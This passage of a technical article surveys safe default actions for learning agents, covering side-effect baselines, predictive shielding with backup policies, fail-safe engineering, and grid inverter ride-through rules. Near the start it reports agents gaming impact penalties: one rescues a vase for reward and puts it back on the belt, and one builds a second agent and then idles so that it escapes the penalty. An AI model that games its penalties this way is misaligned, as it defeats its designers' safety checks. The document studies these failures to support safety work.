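Here s_next is the state after the agent's action, s_baseline is a state to compare it with, d measures the difference between the two, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The proposed measure, relative reachability, captures how much harder it has become to reach other states. An agent that has broken the vase can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact.

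Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one small test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. An agent using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. The *inaction baseline* avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The diner would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent is not penalised for letting it happen.

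The inaction baseline also has a fault. In another test world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes this incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

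But a stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still in mid-air one step later. By the step when it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, in which they simulate a long run of no-ops after the agent's action and another after a no-op, then compare the two futures.

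#### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues point out that all this works badly for an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. A comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the opposite error. The rollouts can penalise the agent repeatedly for turning the wheel, since staying on the road leads to a different future from crashing. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

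The main text of that post also describes how an agent could build a second agent to do its work and then choose the no-op at every step. Its own action would then match the baseline action, so without rollouts the penalty would be zero no matter what the second agent did.

Krakovna later came to oppose the stepwise baseline because of examples like the one in Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to leave the house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. The original inaction baseline compares the outcome to one where the door is closed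 and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

The 2020 paper recommends this baseline, even though it brings back the problem of the vase on the belt. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna argued that the reward function should deal with that problem by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. She wasn't sure how widely this would work. When the task is to find a cure for cancer, it is hard to list all the good consequences that the agent shouldn't undo.

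#### What happens by default

Krakovna and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". The baseline for a driver can therefore be a car that crashes, which may seem strange. Doing nothing can have bad results, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't side effects of its actions.

This is a reasonable answer for an agent that could have stayed out of the situation. A robot that stands in the corridor while a patient trips didn't cause the fall. The answer is less convincing for a car that is already moving, because the agent's own driving made inaction dangerous. Unlike the stepwise baseline, the inaction baseline partly allows for this, since it starts at the beginning of the episode, when the car may still have been parked.

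In any case, the reply doesn't apply to default actions. A program uses the baseline only as a hypothetical for calculating a penalty, but it actually executes the default action. The designer of a default therefore has to consider what *should* happen, and a penalty of zero for doing nothing isn't evidence that doing nothing is safe.

The baseline also needs a definition of "nothing". Krakovna told AXRP that most test worlds have a clear one, but the real world doesn't. The 2018 paper assumes a no-op with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In the 2020 experiments, the program estimated the no-op's effect from the agent's experience and predicted no change wherever the agent hadn't tried it. This gave much the same results as an exact model in those small worlds. The prediction of no change would be wrong for a car travelling on a winding road, because the car keeps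 moving when nobody steers.

### Measuring harm against a safe default

A common way to train a safe agent is to raise the penalty for violations until they stop. If the agent sometimes starts in a state where a violation is unavoidable, the violations never stop, so the penalty keeps growing and learning fails. To avoid this, Vaskov and colleagues compare the agent with a default policy that is meant to avoid violations, such as maximum braking, and penalise only the violations that the agent caused or made worse.

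To find these, their program takes a state the agent visited, reruns the same situation with the default policy in control, and compares the two outcomes. In slightly simplified form,

harm = E[ max(0, G_agent − max(0, G_default)) ]

where G is the largest discounted value of the constraint function g from that point on, so a positive G is a violation. The inner maximum means that the agent gets no blame for keeping a smaller safety margin than the default would, as long as it stays within the limits.

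After coasting for four steps, the car is 20 metres from the barrier. If g measures the impact speed and there is no discounting, an agent that brakes fully at once does no harm by this definition, even though it hits the barrier at about 9 metres per second. An agent that coasts for another half second before braking hits it at about 15.5 metres per second, so its harm is about 6.5. If the program had made the comparison before the fourth idle step, when braking would still have avoided the crash, the full impact speed would have counted as harm.

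Rerunning the *same* situation matters because averages can hide harm. Suppose half of all roads are dry and half are icy. The default policy causes a violation of 0 on dry roads and 2 on ice, while the agent causes 2 on dry roads and 0 on ice. Both average 1, so comparing the averages shows no harm. But the agent's harm is 2 on dry roads and 0 on ice, or 1 on average, because doing better than the default on ice doesn't offset doing worse on dry roads.

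Vaskov and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover on a U-shaped track of uncertain slipperiness, and on a lorry parking with a trailer. Both default policies brake as hard as possible, but the rover's steers towards the middle of the track, while the lorry's holds the wheels at their current angle. Half of the rovers and 22% of the lorries started in states where the default policy couldn't have avoided a violation.

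The table shows part of the results. "Success" is the share of agents that reached the goal safely, among those that started where the default would have stayed safe.

| Training constraint | Rover: success | Rover: did harm | Lorry: success | Lorry: did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Probability of any violation, safe starts only | 96% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
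| Direct Behavior Specification (earlier method) | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |

The harm constraints did best, though the rover results are close. Limiting the amount of harm worked better for the lorry, apparently because the lorry can reach zero harm only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, and the learning algorithm rarely samples an action at the end of its range. Some trained agents also avoided violations that the default policy would have caused. This happened more often with the lorry, and Vaskov and colleagues suggest that a default with evasive steering would have done better than braking alone.

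The experiments don't include a harm constraint with a do-nothing default, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the safe default and how much from replaying the same situation. The replay also needs a simulator that can repeat the same random events, which nobody has for a real road. But the definition would make little sense with a no-op as the default on the winding road, because the no-op crashes too, so an agent that crashed would count as doing no harm.

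### Where a no-op is a sound default

Doing nothing is most clearly safe in a turn-based environment that waits for the agent. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that inaction regret arises only in real time. If a program rejects an illegal move in a puzzle and leaves the board alone, the player can try again from the same position. Doing nothing can be unsafe in a game against an opponent, who gets a free move when the agent skips a turn, and in any game with a clock.

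Static tasks are nearly as easy. If nothing moves unless the agent moves it, an idle step leads back to the same state, which passes the test if that state is in the control-invariant set. This is why the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical in the box-pushing world that Krakovna and colleagues used. A task with a deadline isn't really static, because idling uses up time. The no-op also must not cause movement. A robot arm above an empty table can wait indefinitely if the no-op keeps its position target unchanged, but not if it repeats the last velocity command.

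Slow, stable processes change, but they drift back towards a safe state without help. Suppose the growth factor in the earlier example is 0.9 instead of 1.2, which might describe the temperature of a well-insulated storeroom relative to its target. With zero input, the error shrinks by 10% per step. Disturbances of up to 0.2 per step can't push it out of the safe set, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2, so the agent can safely do nothing indefinitely. But a no-op that holds the last input can still be unsafe, like leaving a heater stuck on. If that input was 0.3, the error climbs towards 3 and passes the limit of 2 at the 11th step.

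In an unstable or fast system, a no-op can still be a sound default for a limited number of steps. The system can calculate the largest k that passes the test from the current state and count consecutive idle steps. The car's limit is three steps, and the limit for the overloaded line in the Grid2Op example was at most two. Once the limit is reached, the system has to execute something else, and a backup policy has to be ready by then.

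## Choosing a substitute action that keeps the system safe

A *backup policy* is a controller that brings the system into a *terminal set* within a fixed time, without leaving the safe set on the way, and then keeps it there. Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a parked trolley in an otherwise empty corridor, and it can brake at 2 m/s². "Brake as hard as possible" is a backup policy here. Its terminal set contains every state in which the robot stands still without touching the trolley, and the robot reaches it in half a second, after travelling 25 centimetres.

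Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, define the *recoverable set*, the states from which a backup policy works, as

R = { s : φ_τ(s) is safe for every τ from 0 to T, and φ_T(s) is in the terminal set }

Here φ_τ(s) is the state the system reaches after following the backup policy from s for τ seconds, and T is the time limit. At 1 metre per second, the robot is in R if it is at least 25 centimetres from the trolley. Like the hard-braking set that Vaskov and colleagues used, R is a cautious approximation of the control-invariant set.

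A *fallback policy*, as Kim and colleagues use the term, is only a candidate. The system simulates it for a few seconds and checks that nothing goes wrong in that time. In their simulated hospital, stretchers move at 3.0 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 2.85. Suppose a stretcher is 3 metres behind a robot that is already driving away at top speed. The stretcher gains only about 1.1 metres in the 7.2 seconds that the program simulates, so "drive away" passes the check. But the stretcher catches the robot after 20 seconds unless the robot leaves the corridor first.

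### Predictive shielding

Engineers use the term *runtime assurance* for a set-up in which a capable but unverified controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted one stands by to take over. Predictive shielding is one version of it. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates one step with the agent's proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy up to the time limit.
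3. If the simulated path stays in the safe set and ends in the terminal set, it executes the agent's action.
4. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action, which the previous check has already covered.

The car in the earlier example is 60 metres from a barrier, is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. If the agent proposes to coast at every half-second step, the shield lets the car coast at the first three checks, because another step would leave 50, 40 and then 30 metres. At the fourth check, another step would leave only 20 metres, so the shield brakes instead. The car is still 30 metres from the barrier, and the shield already simulated a stop from that distance at the third check.

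The shield repeats its check at every step, so once the car has slowed to 8 metres per second, coasting passes the check again for one step. The car then stops 1 metre short of the barrier, whereas it would have stopped 5 metres short if the shield had kept braking.

### Why a safe option always remains

The proof is by induction. The claim is that, at every step, running the backup policy from the present state is safe.

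- At the first step, this is an assumption.
- Suppose the claim holds at some step. If the agent's action passes the check, the check has just shown that the backup policy is safe from the next state. If the action fails, the shield runs the backup policy, and the system moves one step along a path that is already known to be safe. The rest of that path leads into the terminal set, where the policy can keep the system indefinitely. Either way, the claim holds at the next step.

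The terminal set is essential because without it, a fallback policy that passes a three-second simulation is known to be safe only for those three seconds. One step later, less than three seconds of that safe path remain, and nothing is known about what comes after it.

The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The designer therefore has to verify only the backup policy, which can be far simpler than the agent's neural network (Goodall, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*).

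But the proof has several assumptions, the first of which is that the system starts in a safe state. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use a safety controller that has at least one safe action in every state of its domain. Their shield allows an action only if every state the action could lead to is in that domain, and they prove that the system then stays safe if it starts in the domain.

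The second assumption is that the model is correct, including the disturbances it allows for and its list of obstacles. If somebody steps out of a doorway after the check, the safe set changes, and the certified stop may no longer be safe.

The sensors and actuators also have to work. If the brakes fade, the real vehicle can't stop as it did in the simulation. More checking won't help, but redundant hardware may.

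Finally, the check has to finish in time. A late check can count as a failed one, because the backup policy from the previous step is still safe, but a shield that is always late will block every action the agent proposes.

### Why braking is always available in a train model

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give an example in which the backup action needs no simulation at all. A train at position x, moving at speed v, has to stop before point e on the track. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. The braking distance is v²/(2B), so the train can still stop in time if

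x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

While the train brakes, x grows at rate v and the braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so the left side stays constant. If the condition holds when the train starts to brake, it holds throughout braking. The controller can therefore brake in any state without a check.

Acceleration makes the left side grow, so the model allows it only if the condition would still hold after T seconds:

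x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Suppose B is 1 m/s², A is 0.5 m/s² and T is 2 seconds. At 20 m/s, the train needs 200 metres to stop, but it may accelerate only if it has at least 261.5 metres left.

The proof assumes that the train starts in a state where the first condition holds. If it starts at 20 metres per second with only 150 metres left, the model still permits braking, but the train passes e at 10 metres per second. Braking is therefore "always available" in the sense that the controller may always brake, but it is guaranteed to be safe only if the train starts in a safe state and the brakes deliver B.

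### When one backup policy isn't enough

A policy that worked when the designer verified it can stop working when conditions change. Kim and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, the hospital robot had to avoid 50 moving people and two or three stretchers that filled the width of the corridor. Stopping left the robot in the stretchers' path, and it couldn't outrun them, so it had to wait in a side room until they passed. In the second, a car travelling at about 10 metres per second came to a patch of black ice with one or two obstacles on it. The ice cut the tyres' grip to a quarter, so braking alone often wasn't enough.

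One safety filter simulates a library of policies at every step. For a hospital robot, these include stopping, reversing, driving in 12 different directions and entering nearby rooms. For each policy whose simulated path stays safe, the filter calculates which inputs would preserve a safety margin along that path. It selects the policy that leaves the widest range of inputs, then executes the input in that range closest to the agent's proposed input. The method is a type of *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of the safe set.

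The table shows the results of 100 trials on each task. In the corridor, the fixed policy was for the robot to go back the way it had come. On the ice, Kim and colleagues tried three fixed policies separately (braking, changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right), so the table gives a range.

| Filter | Corridor: reached the goal | Ice: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive shielding, one fixed policy | 4% | 20–27% |
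| Barrier function, one fixed policy | 0% | 22–86% |
| Library, smallest change to the agent's action | 1% | 66% |
| Library, widest choice of inputs | 86% | 100% |

The comparison with the fixed policies isn't quite fair in the corridor, because those filters had no policy for entering a room. But the two library filters chose from the same policies, and one succeeded in 86% of trials while the other succeeded in 1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing the smallest change favours continuing along the planned route until it is too late to get out of the way. The least disruptive safe action can therefore be a poor substitute if it removes options the system will need a few seconds later.

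A larger library also helped a simulated drone in a crowded warehouse. Eight of 100 flights failed when the drone had four directions to choose from, and none failed when it had 64. Average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds per step. On another drone task, a barrier function with one fixed policy already succeeded in 99% of trials, so a library isn't always worth adding.

Computing time can rule out a method that is otherwise safe. An older filter with several backup policies also had no failures on the ice in simulation. But it took 494 milliseconds per step, and the car's controller updated every 50 milliseconds, so the filter would be too slow for a real car.

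The library filter usually can't guarantee permanent safety, because most of its policies are only fallbacks. If none of them passes, it runs the one with the largest safety margin, which may still be unsafe. Kim and colleagues prove permanent safety for a library containing only suitable backup policies, using an induction much like the one above, but the proof holds only if the dynamics and constraints stay fixed.

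### Recovery-based shielding with a learned model

All of these checks need a model of how the system moves. Goodall's method learns one during training using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an error estimate with each prediction. From the current state, the shield predicts a region of likely states for each later step, first under the agent's action and then under the backup policy. Every region must lie inside the safe set, and the last must also lie inside the terminal set.

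The guarantee is probabilistic because the model is uncertain. The designer allows a small chance of failure at each step, and these chances add up. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the guarantee is that at least 90% of episodes stay safe. Goodall calculates the regions with formulas instead of random sampling. Sampling would need about 46,000 simulated runs per check to confirm a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. In a timing test, even 5,000 samples took about 18 times as long as the formulas.

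Goodall tested the method on ten tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows results on four of these tasks for the method, a predictive shield that uses the exact dynamics, and a version of PPO that penalises violations. Higher returns are better, and the brackets show how often PPO stayed safe. Both shields were safe in every test at the end of training.

| Task | Shield with learned model | Shield with exact model | PPO with a penalty |
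|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 30.7 | 43.2 | 171.0 (81%) |
| Driving up a hill, away from a wall | 91.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 (88%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 (0%) |

Among the methods that were always safe, the new shield had the best or joint-best return on seven of the ten tasks, even though the exact-model shield had the added advantage of running without noise or disturbances. On the cart, though, staying safe meant losing most of the reward that PPO earned.

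The perfect safety record covers only the end of training. Before the model had enough data, the shield failed to prevent some violations, which would have been accidents on a physical robot. The method also needs a backup policy and its terminal set from the start, and calculating them requires a model. For the hopping robot, that model came from the simulator, so the dynamics weren't unknown to the designer.

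The hopping robot's score of 1,000 is also less impressive than it looks, because the robot earns exactly that for staying upright for 1,000 steps without hopping anywhere. The shield overrode the agent at every step. Goodall attributes this to the simple backup controller and the small terminal set, and regards finding larger terminal sets for such robots as an open problem.

### Ordered fallbacks and how often they run

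The hopping robot has a perfect safety record and does nothing useful. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, argue that designers should therefore report how often each fallback runs, alongside the collision rate. In their system, a learned model ranks several candidate actions, and a fixed check removes any that break the robot's physical limits or safety constraints. If no candidate is left, the robot works through four fallbacks in order:

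1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that the designer has verified in advance for every state in the robot's operating range.
2. Recover, by retracing its last movements to the most recent state in which it had an admissible action.
3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety among them and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Ask a human to take over by remote control, and save the observations for later analysis.

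The robot is supposed to try each fallback on the list until one succeeds. Stopping, the first fallback, should always be possible, so "succeeds" presumably means that the robot can return to its task. Otherwise it would never try the second.

The order makes sense because stopping gives the robot time for the slower options. But it only works if the robot can safely stay where it stopped until a human answers, which may take minutes. The robot couldn't safely stay in the corridor with the stretchers. Retracing needs its own check, because somebody may have walked up behind the robot.

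A robot can keep its collision rate low by stopping often, especially if the rate is measured per hour. Suppose two robots each work for 1,000 hours without a collision. One makes 10,000 deliveries and is stopped by the shield 50 times, while the other makes 200 deliveries and is stopped 30,000 times. Their collision rates are identical, but the second robot has hardly been tested in motion. Its frequent stops may also shift risk to other people, such as a nurse who has to push a bed around it. Reporting each type of fallback separately is more useful than giving a total, since a brief stop disrupts work much less than a call to a human operator.

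### Over-caution and unreliable models

A common objection to shields is that they block harmless actions. A predictive shield blocks any action after which the backup policy couldn't keep the system safe, even if the agent's own plan would. If the hospital robot is about to steer around the trolley but its backup policy brakes in a straight line, the shield will intervene once the robot is within braking distance of the trolley.

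Kim and colleagues add the agent's own policy to the library, so that the filter can also check whether the agent's plan is safe. This should remove many needless interventions, but it weakens the guarantee. The agent's policy has no terminal set, so a successful simulation shows only that the plan is safe for the next few seconds.

A shield can also be made cautious by giving it a pessimistic model. Feng and colleagues make theirs less restrictive as it gathers measurements. In their second train model, the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield's calculations use only the guaranteed braking rate, which is the lowest plausible θ times the braking command B, minus the highest plausible φ. Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.7 and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed rate is then 0.6 m/s², and the train needs 333 metres to stop from 20 metres per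 second. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, it needs only 215 metres. Because the measurements are noisy, safety then holds with high probability, not with certainty.

Jin and colleagues point out that most shields intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, so the system can swing back and forth at the edge of the safe set or get stuck and never finish its task. The car that braked, coasted and braked again in front of the barrier is a mild case. Their shield checks several steps ahead. If the agent's plan would become unsafe within those steps, the program simulates possible futures with the shield switched on, updates the agent's action values for the nearby states, and picks a safe action that leads towards the goal. In small grid worlds, even a short look ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. But they assume a complete model and an unchanging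 environment when they argue that the method finds the best safe behaviour.

The harder objection is that nobody has an accurate model of a busy corridor. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, describes how prediction errors build up over a simulated path. It also notes that a planner tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, because those actions look best.

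Predictive shielding is less vulnerable to both problems than a planner. It needs accurate predictions only for one step plus the time the backup policy takes, which is about half a second for a robot braking from walking pace. It also doesn't search for the plan with the best prediction, although an agent that trains with the shield may still learn which unsafe actions the model wrongly treats as safe. The objection is therefore fairly weak for a train with well-understood brakes. It is much stronger for a legged robot or a corridor full of people, where stopping may not be safe and the shield has to predict what others will do. Some errors can't be caught by any check that uses the same model. Zhong and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover loads missing from the model or blind spots in the sensors, and a delivery robot is likely to meet both.

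## Fail-safe and fail-operational design in control engineering

Control engineers chose default actions long before anyone trained a reinforcement learning agent, because a machine can keep moving after a wire breaks or its computer crashes. They use terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" to describe what a design does after a fault.

In a *fail-safe* design, a fault brings the system to a state that is safe without further control. The hospital robot could have brakes that a spring presses shut and an electromagnet holds open, so a dead battery stops the robot. In a *fail-silent* design, a faulty component stops producing output, which keeps the fault from spreading to other components (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020, *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*). In a *fail-operational* design, the system keeps performing its function after the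 fault, perhaps in reduced form. If one of a robot's two drive motors fails, the robot might finish its delivery at half speed on the other.

Fail-silence alone doesn't make a system safe, because the effect of silence depends on the rest of the machine. If the computer that controls a robot's speed goes silent while the robot is on a ramp, spring-loaded brakes that close without a signal will stop the robot. Without such brakes, it will roll down the ramp.

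### States that stay safe without control

A fail-safe design needs a *passive safe state*, in which the system stays safe with no power and no commands. The system must also be able to reach that state in time from every operating state. A backup policy's terminal set is less demanding, because a controller may keep working there indefinitely. A hovering drone can be in a terminal set, but it isn't in a passive safe state, because it falls when its motors stop.

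| System | Passive safe state | Can the system reach it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Train approaching a signal | Standing at a red signal | Yes, if it has room to brake |
| Gas burner | Fuel valve closed | Yes, within seconds |
| Nuclear reactor | Shut down, with fuel too cool to need pumps | Not in most designs, because the fuel needs active cooling first |
| Airliner in flight | Parked on the ground | Only with controlled flight, which may take hours |

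#### Railway signals

Many railways detect trains with a *track circuit*. A battery at one end of a stretch of track sends a small current along one rail, through a relay at the far end and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay closed, and the signal can show green only while the relay is closed. When a train arrives, its wheels connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the signal turns red. A flat battery, a broken wire or a broken rail also turns the signal red.

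The engineers have arranged the hardware so that zero input produces the cautious action, but this covers only the faults they thought of. For example, rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, and the signal behind the standing train then stays green.

For a red signal to work, the train also needs enough distance to stop. The train in the earlier example needs 200 metres, so it can't stop at a signal that turns red 100 metres ahead. This does no harm if the signal turned red only because its battery died and the track ahead is clear, but if another train is standing there, the signal has failed to protect it. Railways therefore place warning signals further back.

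Standing still can be dangerous. In 1972 a dining car caught fire in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, and the crew stopped the train inside the tunnel, as the rules required. Thirty people died, and the railway later changed its rules so that a burning train keeps going until it is out of the tunnel.

#### Valves

In many industrial valves, compressed air pushes against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring moves the valve to one end of its travel, and the engineer decides which end by choosing how to mount the spring. Other valves have no spring and can lock in their last position.

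| Valve | Position without air | Hazard that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel to a burner | Closed | Unburnt fuel could collect and explode |
| Cooling water to a vessel where a reaction gives off heat | Open | The vessel could overheat |
| Long water pipeline | Last position | Sudden closure sends a pressure wave that can burst the pipe |

Suppose the vessel holds 2,000 kilograms of liquid that takes 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 100 kilowatts. If the cooling valve closed, the liquid would warm by 1.5 degrees per minute. With a margin of 30 degrees, the operators would have at most 20 minutes, and probably less, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the valve opened fully instead, the worst likely result would be a spoiled batch.

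Keeping a valve in its last position is a held input, so it is only as safe as that position was when the air failed. The failure of a shared air supply also moves every valve in the plant at once. If ten vessels share a pump that can feed only four fully open valves, "fail open" may leave all ten short of water, even though it is right for each vessel alone.

#### Reactors and aircraft

In a common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop and the chain reaction stops within seconds. This part of the design is fail-safe, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat. The heat is roughly 6% of full power just after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil off about 13 kilograms of water per second.

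US regulations in the eCFR pair the capability to "shut down the reactor" with the capability to "maintain it in a safe shutdown condition". At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out most of the backup power, the cooling failed, and three cores melted.

An airliner in flight has no passive safe state within reach, because even when gliding without engines it needs a pilot or an automatic system to move its control surfaces. Fu and colleagues give the Boeing 777's flight controls as an example of *triple modular redundancy*, in which three channels do the same job and a voter compares their outputs. If one channel fails, the other two keep working.

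A fail-operational system can be built from fail-silent parts. Two channels are enough to survive one fault if a faulty channel reliably goes silent. If it may keep sending wrong commands, the system needs three, because a voter can't identify the faulty channel by comparing only two.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) criticises ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, for tacitly assuming a passive safe state, in which the car is safe once the faulty function is off. The standard grew out of functions such as stability control. The assumption is reasonable while a person is steering, but not when the faulty function is driving the car. According to Schildbach, a second edition, then due in 2018, would deal with functions that have to stay available.

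### Solar inverters and the Blue Cut fire

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current of the grid. In North America this current alternates 60 times per second (60 hertz). If generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops, and if it drops too far, relays disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. The grid's protection equipment cleared all of them normally, in a fraction of a second, but four still caused substantial losses of solar power. The largest loss, at 11:45, was 1,178 megawatts. The solar plants had stopped by themselves, although the fault hadn't cut any of them off from the grid.

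The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability rules, investigated with a joint task force. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss to three causes:

- About 700 megawatts shut down because of a wrong measurement. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and inverters calculated from the distorted wave that the frequency had fallen below 57 hertz. Their settings made them trip within 10 milliseconds and stay off for about five minutes. The grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.
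- About 450 megawatts went into *momentary cessation*. Most installed inverters stopped feeding in current whenever the voltage was below 90% or above 110% of normal. They stayed connected and restarted soon after the voltage recovered, but took about two minutes to ramp back to their earlier output.
- About 100 megawatts tripped on excess direct current, for reasons the manufacturers hadn't yet found.

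Both tripping and momentary cessation set the inverter's output to zero. For a single inverter, this is a cautious default, because abnormal voltage can damage its electronics and losing its power has a negligible effect on the grid. But when a fault makes hundreds of megawatts of inverters stop together, the grid loses generation just as it is recovering from the fault.

The grid's frequency stayed well above 59.5 hertz, the level at which the western grid starts to disconnect customers, and recovered in about seven minutes. But a larger loss could be dangerous. Solar plants already supplied up to 47% of demand in the area on some days, and simulations for the investigation found that one fault could push the voltage below 90% of nominal at inverters carrying about 7,200 megawatts.

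#### How the wrong default got into the inverters

NERC's rule at the time, PRC-024-2, defined a range of frequencies and durations within which a generator must not trip. Outside that range, a generator was allowed, but not required, to trip if it needed to protect itself. But the table for the western grid had the entry "Instantaneous Trip" beside 57 hertz, and many inverter manufacturers took this to mean that their products had to trip at that frequency. Some manufacturers and plant owners also thought that momentary cessation didn't count as tripping, so they allowed it inside the no-trip range.

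A second source was IEEE 1547, a standard written for small generators on local distribution lines. It makes sense for these generators to disconnect promptly, because one that keeps a line live after the utility has switched it off for repairs can electrocute the repair crew. Many manufacturers used the same settings for large solar plants on the transmission grid, where disconnecting by default became a hazard. The plants' owners had little choice, because the electrical code required a certificate whose tests were based on IEEE 1547.

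The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before a low-frequency trip and two seconds before a high-frequency trip, long enough for the distortion to pass. Momentary cessation was harder to remove, because at least one manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement. As an interim measure, investigators recommended that paused inverters return to their earlier output within five seconds.

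#### The ride-through rules

Similar losses continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers one during another California fire in October 2017. pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026) describes a worse one near Odessa, Texas, in 2022, when solar and conventional plants lost 2,555 megawatts after a routine fault and the frequency dropped to 59.7 hertz.

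In July 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved a new rule, PRC-029-1. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) defines *ride-through* to mean that a plant "remains connected and continues to operate" during a disturbance in voltage or frequency. The old rule covered the settings of protective relays, while the new one covers how the plant behaves. It restricts both tripping and momentary cessation within a "must ride-through zone" of voltages, frequencies and durations.

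The rule has four exceptions to protect hardware from damage, and an inverter may trip if the voltage deviates more than four times within ten seconds. Older plants can also get an exemption from requirements their hardware can't meet, which lasts until they replace that hardware.

The exemptions drew criticism from opposite directions. The wind developer Ørsted argued that the requirements could delay or cancel projects, leaving the grid short of generation. Louisiana's utility regulator argued that lenient treatment of older plants put reliability at risk. Both objections concern grid safety, so FERC couldn't settle the matter by choosing the stricter rule. It approved the standard and asked NERC to study two of the disputed cases further and to report later on how the exemptions affect reliability.

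The rule took effect for the larger plants on 1 October 2026, and smaller ones have until 1 January 2027, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). The letter also mentions leniency in enforcement because manufacturers and suppliers don't have enough qualified staff to update every plant in time. NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026) records that a revised version, PRC-029-2, passed an industry ballot in July 2026 with 88% support. Replacing the 10-millisecond default has taken ten years so far.

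#### The same problem on the demand side

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a power line out of service in northern Virginia. The protection equipment cleared the fault correctly, but data centres across the area switched to their own backup power, and PJM, which runs the grid there, lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand. The first disconnections, totalling 2,970 megawatts, raised the grid's voltage, which triggered another 1,099 megawatts of disconnections. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the overall drop.) PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes and reported no significant effects on reliability.

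Switching to backup power works as a fail-operational design for a data centre, because the servers keep running. But the switch suddenly disturbs the grid, which makes other data centres switch too.

Two sensible defaults can also interact badly. After a fault, a utility often reconnects the line automatically a few times to check whether the fault has cleared, and each attempt can cause another voltage dip. Power Magazine describes data-centre equipment that counts these dips, typically switches to backup power after three in one minute, and stays on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand. In 2024 this combination kept about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre demand off the grid for hours.

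NERC is now writing rules for data centres as well. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the first set would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected to lines of at least 100 kilovolts, and that it still needs approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. PJM does not expect requirements for riding through voltage and frequency disturbances until 2027.

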